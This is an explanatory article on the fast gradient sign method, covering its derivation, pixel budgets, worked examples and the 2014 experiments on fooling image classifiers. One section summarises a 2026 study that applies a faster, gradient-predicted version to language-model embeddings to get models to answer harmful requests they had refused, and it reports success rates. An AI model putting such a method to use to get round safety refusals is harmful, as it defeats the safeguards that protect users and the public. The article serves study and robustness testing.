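# The fast gradient sign method and what it measures about image classifiers

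## Image classifiers, loss gradients and pixel budgets

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image slightly to make an image classifier get it wrong. It changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, and uses the gradient of the classifier's loss to determine whether each pixel becomes brighter or darker. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. FGSM needs only one gradient computation per image to produce a candidate, so people still use it as a quick test of how fragile a classifier is.

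### From pixels to a loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of h by w pixels has hw numbers, and a colour image has 3hw, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a dataset common in small experiments, has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. In papers on adversarial examples, "pixel" often means one of these numbers, so a colour pixel counts as three.

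The classifier is a function from this list to one score per class. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the raw scores, or logits, are $z = Z(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest $p_i$. For example, if the logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax outputs are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts the first class.

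The loss is a single number for how badly these outputs fit the correct label y. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss,

$$J(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. If the first class is correct in the example above, the loss is 0.41. If the third is correct, it is 2.41. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and it has no upper limit. It can also rise a good deal while the label stays put: lowering the first logit from 2 to 1.2 takes the loss from 0.41 to 0.75, and the first class still wins. Change in loss and change in accuracy are therefore separate measurements.

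### The gradient for training and the gradient for attack

A gradient is the list of a function's slopes, one for each variable. Training holds the images fixed and computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, $\nabla_\theta J$. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many images. An attack holds the weights fixed and computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, $\nabla_x J$, called the input gradient. The attacker then adjusts the image to raise the loss, as Inkawhich (2018) explains in *Adversarial Example Generation*, an official tutorial for the PyTorch software library.

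A linear classifier, with logits $z = Wx + b$, makes the difference concrete. Let $e_y$ be the list with a 1 in the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_W J = (p - e_y)\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x J = W^\top (p - e_y)$$

In the three-class example, with the first class correct, $p - e_y$ is about (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). The slope for pixel k is therefore 0.24 times $(W_{2k} - W_{1k})$ plus 0.09 times $(W_{3k} - W_{1k})$. If a pixel has larger weights for the wrong classes than for the correct class, its slope is positive, and brightening it raises the loss. In a deep network, backpropagation carries the same calculation backwards through every layer, so one forward and one backward pass give the slopes for all the pixels.

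FGSM in its basic form is a white-box attack because backpropagation needs the model's weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Few real attackers have full knowledge, and NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against a worst-case adversary. Developers testing their own models already have the weights.

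Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Because the model keeps changing, the examples have to be regenerated throughout training.

### How large a change counts as small

Without a limit on the change, fooling a classifier would be trivial: one could replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Write δ for the difference between the altered image and the original. Two measures of its size recur in the literature, the maximum norm (or L∞ norm) and the L2 norm:

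$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A maximum-norm limit of ε lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. An L2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or all of them slightly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the CIFAR-10 limits at 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 meets the maximum-norm limit but gives an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Changing one value by 0.5 meets the L2 limit but exceeds the maximum-norm limit almost sixteenfold.

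FGSM measures perturbations in the maximum norm, so its budget ε is the most that any single pixel may change. The underlying problem is to find the valid image within ε of the original that has the highest loss. *Superpixel Attack* (2025), which describes a black-box attack, still uses this same formulation.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the norm by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image stores 256 brightness levels and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond differently when every pixel changes by less than that. This argument only covers budgets below one level, so a budget of 8/255, or eight levels, needs a different defence. Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same for any change within the limit. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark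 for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors caught nearly all the images that AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks, had altered at that budget. Other attacks with similar success rates were much harder to detect, so the objection applies to the combination of attack and budget rather than to the budget alone. It also concerns whether an attack would go unnoticed, not whether the classifier's answer is right.

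The numerical value of a pixel budget depends on the units. A budget of 8/255 is 8 on the 0–255 scale of image files and 0.0314 on the 0–1 scale. Many models also preprocess their inputs, commonly by subtracting the average of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation. *Vulnerability Under Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists the CIFAR-10 deviations as 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010. Dividing by these makes the value of the same budget about five times larger than on the 0–1 scale.

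| Pixel scale | One brightness level | A budget of eight levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0039 | 0.0314 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0627 |
| CIFAR-10, normalised by channel | about 0.0195 | 0.155 to 0.157 |

It is easy to apply ε on the wrong scale, and the resulting error can be large. Applying ε = 0.0314 directly to normalised CIFAR-10 images moves each pixel by about 1.6 levels instead of 8, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Inkawhich's tutorial avoids this by undoing the normalisation, adding the perturbation on the 0–1 scale, and normalising again before the image goes back into the network. The tutorial for Captum, another PyTorch tool, instead applies FGSM to inputs that run from −1 to 1, where a given ε moves each pixel by half as many levels as on the 0–1 scale.

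The original FGSM paper reports ε in three different units. For MNIST, ε is 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, or about 64 brightness levels. For GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, ε is 0.007, which is one brightness level after the network converts the image to real numbers but would be nearly two on the 0–1 scale. For CIFAR-10, ε is 0.1 on data that preprocessing had left with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The three values therefore can't be compared directly. Resolution matters as well, because classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accept images of different sizes, so the same ε covers different numbers of pixels.

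### The search that came before

The demand for a fast method goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They wanted the smallest change r that would make a network assign an image x to a chosen wrong class l:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here f gives the predicted label and m is the number of pixel values. The second condition, the "box", keeps every pixel within the valid range. The first is the awkward one, because a label jumps from one class to another and offers no slope to follow. So they swapped it for a penalty, and minimised

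$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x + r,\, l)$$

inside the same box. The loss here refers to the wrong class l, so lowering it makes that class more likely. The constant c sets the price of distortion. If c is too high, the best r is tiny and the label does not change. If it is too low, the label changes but the image moves further than it had to.

For each trial value of c, Szegedy and colleagues ran L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. They adjusted c and repeated this, looking for a value that barely produced the wrong label. The procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation and a smaller change may exist.

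The attack succeeded on every image tested, across all the networks in the study. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each had a test error of 1.54%, but an average distortion of about 0.065 reduced its accuracy to 0%. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel on the 0–1 scale, so 0.065 is about 17 levels out of 255, or an L2 norm of 1.8 over the whole image. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the average distortion over 64 randomly chosen images was 0.0065, a tenth as large, and the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

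Random noise did much less damage than the adversarial changes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about fifteen times the adversarial distortion, made the digits almost unreadable to people, yet accuracy was still 51%. With noise closer in size to the adversarial change, the 200-unit network made no errors at a standard deviation of 0.1 and misclassified 4.3% of images at 0.3. The damage therefore depended much more on the direction of the change than on its size. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. Many of their examples also fooled networks other than the one they had attacked.

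They also trained a small MNIST network on adversarial examples. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the training data. Test error fell below 1.2%. A network of that size had 1.6% error with only a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with carefully tuned dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error improved only when they perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers as well as the pixels.

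Going further was difficult because the search took so much computation. Each image needs several runs of L-BFGS, one for each value of c, and each run computes many gradients, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) later timed the methods on a laptop. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the L-BFGS search took more than 4 seconds per image and FGSM took 20 milliseconds. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, they took more than 50 seconds and 180 milliseconds. At the MNIST speeds, one pass over the 60,000 training images would take nearly three days with L-BFGS and 20 minutes with FGSM, and adversarial training needs many passes. Better hardware shortens both times, but FGSM is at least 200 times faster mostly because it computes fewer gradients.

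FGSM is fast, but it changes images more than L-BFGS does. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the L-BFGS changes averaged 2.4% of the image's L2 norm, while the FGSM changes averaged 12% at the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of images. Carlini and Wagner describe FGSM as designed to be fast rather than optimal.

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that adversarial training had been impractical because its inner loop required a computationally intensive optimisation, and they presented FGSM as the remedy. They also had a theoretical motive. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, describes FGSM as a demonstration that neural networks behave almost linearly, and says it was not meant as a strong attack for measuring robustness.

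## How the fast gradient sign method is derived and run

FGSM replaces the long L-BFGS search with a formula. It treats the loss near the image as a linear function of the pixels, so one gradient is enough to find the change of permitted size that increases the loss most.

### Deriving the step

Write $g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$ for the input gradient at the original image. For a small change δ, the first-order expansion of the loss is

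$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + g\cdot\delta, \qquad g\cdot\delta = \sum_i g_i\delta_i$$

The error of this approximation shrinks faster than δ, so it is negligible for small enough changes, but a budget of practical size may not be small enough.

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker has to make $g\cdot\delta$ as large as possible while keeping $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every pixel. Each pixel has its own limit and adds its own term to the sum, so the attacker can settle each one separately. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is to raise the pixel by the full ε. If $g_i$ is negative, the best choice is to lower it by the full ε. Either way the pixel adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss. If $g_i$ is zero, the move makes no difference to first order, and the convention sign(0) = 0 leaves the pixel alone. Together these choices give

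$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i|g_i| = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

No allowed change does better, because $g\cdot\delta$ is at most $\sum_i|g_i||\delta_i|$, which is at most $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. The quantity $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ is the predicted gain in loss. The altered image is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

The formula uses only the sign of each slope, so a pixel with a tiny slope moves exactly as far as a pixel with a large one. This follows from the maximum norm, which measures only the largest change to any pixel. Once one pixel has moved by ε, moving the others by ε doesn't increase the norm, and even a pixel that barely affects the loss can still raise it slightly.

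### A worked example with four pixels

A logistic regression classifier for four-pixel images computes a score $z = w\cdot x + b$ and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. Let w = (2, −1, 3, −2), b = 0 and x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), where the correct class is positive. The score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 1.3, so the classifier is right.

For the positive class the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. Its slope with respect to pixel i is $-(1-p)w_i$, where p is the probability that the model gives to the positive class. Since 1 − p is always above zero, the sign of each slope is the opposite of the sign of the weight. With ε = 0.2, FGSM makes these changes:

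| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Change | New value | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

The score falls by 1.6, to −0.3, and the classifier now predicts the wrong class. The drop equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × 8. Lecture notes from MIT give the same rule for any linear model, where changing each pixel by at most ε can shift the score by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Here the label flips once ε exceeds 1.3/8, or about 0.16.

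There are sixteen ways to move all four pixels up or down by 0.2, and only this one flips the label. Moving just the second pixel, the least important, in the wrong direction leaves the score at +0.1. An attacker who picked the signs at random would have a one in sixteen chance of success.

For this model FGSM finds the true worst case, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. The loss is a curved function of the pixels, so the linear expansion does not predict its exact value after the step. But the pixels affect the loss only through the score, and the loss always rises as the score moves towards the wrong side. The image with the highest loss is therefore the image with the worst score, and the score really is linear. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, the highest loss within the budget is

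$$\log\left(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)}\right)$$

The 2014 paper's version of this formula also multiplies the $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ term by y, which is right only for the positive class.

With three or more classes, the guarantee fails even if the model is linear. The gradient then combines the weights of several classes in proportions that depend on the predicted probabilities, which change with the image. A single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class. A deep network also adds curvature of its own, so how well one step works depends on how close to linear the network stays.

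### Other ways of limiting the change

The same derivation works for other measures of size. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved it for the whole family of norms $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. For a limit of ε on the p-norm, the best step for the linearised loss is

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_{p^*}}\right)^{\frac{1}{p-1}}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p^*}=1$$

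and the predicted gain is $\varepsilon\|g\|_{p^*}$. Mathematicians call $p^*$ the dual of p. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) derives the same gain directly from the definition of a dual norm. As p grows, the exponent goes to zero, the slopes' sizes drop out and only their signs remain, which gives FGSM.

| Limit on the change | Best step | Predicted gain |
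|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm (FGSM) | every pixel moves by ε, in the direction of its slope's sign | $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ |
| L2 norm | $\varepsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$, so each pixel moves in proportion to its slope | $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ |
| L1 norm (sum of absolute changes) | the pixel with the steepest slope takes the whole budget | $\varepsilon\max_i|g_i|$ |

People often call the L2 version the fast gradient method, without "sign". In the four-pixel example, the FGSM step has an L2 norm of 0.4 and lowers the score by 1.6. An L2 step of the same length changes the pixels by about −0.19, +0.09, −0.28 and +0.19, and lowers the score by 1.70. It lowers the score more because it concentrates the change on the pixels with large weights. However, it changes the third pixel by 0.28, which exceeds a maximum-norm budget of 0.2. Neither step is stronger in general, since each is optimal under a different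 limit on the size of the change.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that another single-step attack, which rotates the image vector by a small angle towards the gradient, also reliably produced adversarial examples.

### Steps towards a chosen class

FGSM pushes the image away from the correct class and leaves open which wrong class the model will choose. To aim for a particular class t, the attacker computes the loss as if t were the correct label, and steps so as to lower it:

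$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t))$$

Apart from the minus sign, the derivation is unchanged.

A common choice of t is the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability for the original image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced this target in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, for an attack that takes many small steps. They chose it because many ImageNet classes are nearly alike, so an attack without a target can end in a trivial mistake, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack makes the model label a dog as something like an aeroplane.

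Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) describe the one-step version in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, along with a variant that picks the target at random. They tested the one-step version on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose first choice was correct for 78.4% of the original images (its top-1 accuracy). On the 0–255 scale, the least-likely-class step cut this to 30.8% at ε = 2, 27.2% at ε = 4 and 8, and 29.5% at ε = 16. For ordinary FGSM, they reported an error rate of about 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32, or an accuracy of 31% to 37%. Aiming at an unlikely class therefore lowered accuracy at least as much as moving away from the correct one. However, these accuracies count every wrong answer as a success for the attacker, so they don't measure how often the model chose the target class. The targeted step also works without the correct label, which matters when the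 model under test has trained on FGSM images.

A targeted step can start from noise. In an appendix to the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues sampled random images and took one step along the gradient of a CIFAR-10 network's probability for a chosen class. The step succeeded every time for frogs and trucks, 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes, and 75.3% on average over the ten classes.

### Running the attack

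Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial runs FGSM on a small convolutional network for MNIST. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Put the network in evaluation mode, which switches off dropout, and classify the original image. If the answer is already wrong, count an error and go on to the next image.
2. Compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels to get g.
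4. Undo the normalisation and add ε sign(g).
5. Clip the result, replacing any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1.
6. Normalise the new image and classify it.

The network's accuracy is 99.12% without an attack. It falls to 96.05% at ε = 0.05, 87.43% at 0.1, 71.08% at 0.15, 48.59% at 0.2, 27.18% at 0.25 and 14.11% at 0.3.

The tutorial computes g on normalised pixels and then applies the step to unnormalised ones. This is harmless because normalisation divides each pixel by a positive number, which rescales the slope without changing its sign. The L2 step also depends on the relative sizes of the slopes, so the same shortcut would give a slightly wrong direction for colour images with a different divisor for each channel.

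Clipping keeps the altered image a valid image. For pixels on the 0–255 scale, Kurakin and colleagues use

$$\min\{255,\; x_i+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\varepsilon,\; x'_i\}\}$$

which enforces the valid range and the budget together. A single FGSM step never exceeds the budget, so only the 0 and 255 have any effect. The ε terms matter for attacks that repeat the step, since several small moves could otherwise add up to more than ε.

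The clipped step is still the best one for the linearised loss, because clipping only shortens the interval in which a pixel may move, and the best choice is still one end of that interval. However, clipping reduces the gain. Most of an MNIST image is background with a value of 0, and a background pixel whose slope is negative cannot get any darker, so it contributes nothing. The predicted gain of $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ counts such pixels in full, so it is too high for images with many black or white pixels.

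The method does not guarantee a misclassification, so Kurakin and colleagues call its output a "candidate adversarial image". Step 6 is needed to find out whether the attack worked.

### What the step costs

An attacker could estimate g without backpropagation by changing one pixel value at a time and recording the change in loss, but for a CIFAR-10 image that takes 3,072 additional forward passes. With backpropagation, the computation time relative to a forward pass does not depend on the number of pixels. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing the whole gradient of a single output takes less than six times as long as computing the output, and typically two to three times as long. Backpropagation needs more memory because it has to store intermediate results from the forward pass.

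An attack can take less computation than a training step. Epoch AI, a research group, counted the arithmetic operations in typical deep networks and found that the backward pass in training takes about twice as many as the forward pass. In most layers, half of those backward operations compute the slopes for the weights, and the other half pass the gradient back to the layer before. FGSM needs only the second half, plus the operations that pass the gradient from the first layer to the pixels. Its backward pass should therefore take about as many operations as a forward pass, if the software skips the weight slopes. Inkawhich's code computes them for every image and then discards them.

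The tutorial still took only 2 minutes and 33 seconds to test seven values of ε on 10,000 images each, including loading the data. That is about 2 milliseconds per image for each value of ε on a graphics processor. It could have run faster by computing one gradient per image and repeating only the final classification for each value, because g does not depend on ε. Adversarial training cannot reuse gradients this way because the weights keep changing, and Lyu and colleagues estimate that a straightforward implementation roughly doubles the training time.

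*Evasion Attacks* (2026) runs FGSM on MNIST and describes it as an important baseline because it is easy to interpret and needs little computation. The paper treats attacks that repeat the FGSM step as the stronger reference.

### Predicting the gradient

Recent work tries to remove the backward pass as well. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, estimate the gradient from numbers that the network produces during the forward pass. They first run ordinary forward and backward passes on a set of training inputs, and record the activations h of one intermediate layer together with the input gradient. They then fit a linear regression from the first to the second. During the attack they compute

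$$\hat g = A\,h(x) + b, \qquad x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$$

where A and b come from the regression. The plus sign is correct here because they use the gradient of the target's score, not of its loss. A linear predictor is the best possible one in an idealised model of very wide networks, in which activations and gradients jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. For real networks the case for it is empirical.

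The experiments concern language models, not image classifiers. The attack changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input text inside the model, and succeeds if the model answers a harmful request it had previously refused. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with requests from the HarmBench test set, ordinary FGSM produced 5.1 altered inputs per second and the predicted version produced 60.5. The success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but successful attacks per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11, an increase of 532%.

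Dropping the backward pass cannot by itself explain a twelvefold speed-up, since by Epoch AI's count that pass accounts for at most about two thirds of the work. Much of the gain presumably comes from ending the forward pass early, which Ciosek and colleagues can do because the predictor needs only an intermediate layer.

The drop in success rate varies widely. On Llama-2-7B, an older model, the rate fell only from 18.6% to 15.4%. On JailbreakBench, a different set of requests, the rate against Qwen2.5-3B fell from 22% to 4%. The predictor also needs refitting for each model, layer, attack objective and type of input. In one configuration, which used the L2 version of the step, fitting took between 159 and 260 seconds, so the method saved time only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacks.

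The trade is worthwhile for generating many adversarial examples, whether for training or for finding failures, because it produces more successful attacks per second. It is less suited to measuring robustness on a fixed set of inputs, where each attack that fails because of a poorly predicted gradient makes the model look safer than it is.

### The 2014 experiments

In the best-known example of FGSM, GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a step of ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look identical to a person. GoogLeNet classified the sign pattern alone as a nematode, not a gibbon, with 8.2% confidence.

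Goodfellow explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a later article for a general audience, that the change to the panda image was made to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) likewise notes that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store the change. Neither account quite matches the 2014 paper's figure of one brightness level, since a change of one full level would survive in a file. If the later accounts are right, saving the picture would have erased the attack, so an attacker would have had to feed numbers directly into the network.

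One photograph also says little about how often the attack works. The 2014 paper gives no error rate for GoogLeNet, and the figures of 63% to 69% for Inception v3 came two years later. For smaller images, Goodfellow and colleagues did measure error rates over test sets:

| Classifier | Test images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
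| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not reported |
| MP-DBM | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not reported |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model is the four-pixel example scaled up to 784 pixels. FGSM raised its error rate on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%, which is the highest rate any attack could reach at that budget because FGSM is exact for this model. The pattern FGSM adds is the sign of each weight, reversed for one of the two digits, and people cannot see anything in it related to 3s or 7s.

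The maxout networks are deeper, and each of their units outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. On MNIST, the maxout network made fewer errors than the softmax classifier but was much more confident. Its error rate of 89.4% is close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits, but its confidence of 97.6% is inconsistent with guessing.

Goodfellow and colleagues used two of the other models to test rival explanations for adversarial examples. The first explanation was that models fail because they learn only to separate the classes, not what real images look like. The MP-DBM, a type of Boltzmann machine, does learn a model of the images, but FGSM raised its error rate on the digits from 0.88% to 97.5%. The second was that adversarial examples exploit quirks of individual networks, which averaging several networks should cancel out. Averaging twelve networks trained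 from different random starting points did not help against an attack on the whole group.

The RBF network's units respond only to inputs close to a learned centre, so its confidence drops as an image moves away from familiar examples. It still got more than half the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on the original test images. The error rate alone doesn't show that a user could have discarded the wrong answers by setting a confidence threshold.

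A budget of ε = 0.25 visibly alters MNIST images, turning their black backgrounds a mottled grey. Inkawhich notes that the changes start to show at ε = 0.15.

The precision of 8-bit images cannot justify a budget of ε = 0.25, so Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that MNIST images are nearly binary, with each pixel recording either ink or no ink. At this budget, a blank pixel rises to at most 0.25 and a fully inked one falls to at least 0.75, so the two remain distinct and people can still read the digits easily. If the images were strictly binary, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 would undo the attack completely. The altered image therefore still contains the information needed for the right answer, and it is reasonable to count the errors against the classifier. This argument depends on the images being almost black and white, so it does not apply to photographs, where a shift of 64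 levels can erase real detail.

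## Does near-linearity explain why one step is enough?

FGSM relies on the loss being roughly linear near an image. Goodfellow and colleagues went further and claimed that neural networks have adversarial examples because they are too close to linear. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that the cause was extreme nonlinearity, which would leave tiny pockets of error among ordinary images. The linear explanation has to account for why a small change to every pixel can alter the label, and why a single gradient is often enough to find such a change. Later work supports it better on the second point than on the first.

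### The 2014 argument

The argument has three premises:

1. In a linear model with score w·x, the best change within the budget shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n pixel values and an average absolute weight of m, the shift is εmn.
2. This shift grows with n while ε stays the same.
3. Trained networks behave almost linearly near the images they classify.

Many changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in a network's output. For example, with an average weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the score shifts by 0.39 for an image with 784 pixels and by 75 for one with 150,528. This example assumes that the average weight stays fixed as the image grows, an assumption that later work rejected.

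The third premise rests partly on how engineers design networks. A ReLU unit, the most common kind, passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for the rest, so it is linear on either side of zero. Maxout units are also made of linear parts. Designers choose such units because gradients flow through them easily, which makes the networks easy to train. On this view, the same linearity also makes the networks vulnerable to small perturbations.

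### Why random noise does so little

The same arithmetic explains why random noise of equal size is nearly harmless. Suppose every pixel moves up or down by ε at random. To first order, the loss changes by a sum of terms $\pm\varepsilon g_i$, most of which cancel. The sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2} = \varepsilon\|g\|_2$$

FGSM gains $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ because none of its terms cancel, so its advantage over typical noise is the ratio $\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2$. This ratio is 1 if a single pixel has all the slope, and $\sqrt{n}$ if all the slopes are equally steep. If the slopes follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the average absolute slope is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times the standard deviation, so the ratio is about $0.80\sqrt{n}$.

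| Input | Pixel values | FGSM gain relative to typical noise | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 22 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 44 | 55 |
| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 310 | 388 |

The ratio is lower when the gradient is concentrated on a few parts of the image. Even so, the gain from noise on an MNIST digit would have to be about eleven standard deviations above its average to reach half of FGSM's gain, which in practice never happens.

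Random noise is also a poor substitute for FGSM in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another with changes drawn uniformly from −0.25 to 0.25. FGSM at ε = 0.25 still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% respectively, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on FGSM images. These results fit the argument that random changes mostly cancel out in a linear model, but they don't show that linearity is the cause, since random noise would also miss adversarial examples that lay in small isolated pockets.

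### Signs of linearity in trained networks

To look for pockets directly, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along the FGSM direction, from negative to positive ε, and plotted a maxout network's ten logits. The logits followed straight segments, and the wrong labels held over wide ranges of ε. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions along this line, which is evidence against pockets. The plot is weaker evidence for linearity, because it covers a single image and a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction. The only surprise is how little the slope changes from piece to piece.

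A second test checked whether different models make the same mistakes, as they should if networks trained on the same data all resemble the same linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep maxout network and gave the altered digits to a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear apart from its final softmax, and to an RBF network, which is not linear. On the digits that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap came from the models' different error rates. Among digits that both models got wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

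The RBF network's 54.3% is a better baseline for the 84.6% than the 11% expected if each model picked at random among nine wrong digits. Some digits look alike, and any reasonable classifier will confuse them in similar ways. The gap between 54.3% and 84.6% suggests that a linear component accounts for a good part of the shared mistakes, though Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that it does not account for all of them.

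The RBF network's low confidence on the adversarial examples it misclassifies, 1.2% on average, is the main evidence that less linear models fail differently. A linear score grows without limit as an input moves away from the training data, while an RBF unit's response falls toward zero. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this difference on 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, counting an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of them, the softmax classifier on 59.8% and the RBF network on none. Part of the maxout figure comes from the softmax function, which forces the probabilities to sum to 1. The rate fell to 68% when each digit had an independent output.

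RBF networks are not a practical remedy. They generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues built deeper models with similar units, every version that resisted the attack also had a high error rate on its training images.

### Whether larger images are more vulnerable

The 2014 argument implies that vulnerability should grow in proportion to the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) that the clean score w·x is also a sum over n pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the score grows as fast as the shift caused by the perturbation, and the attacker gains nothing from a larger image.

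They tested this on 3s and 7s from MNIST, at the original 28 × 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 × 200. They used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. To cause misclassification of 99% of the digits, the perturbation needed an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

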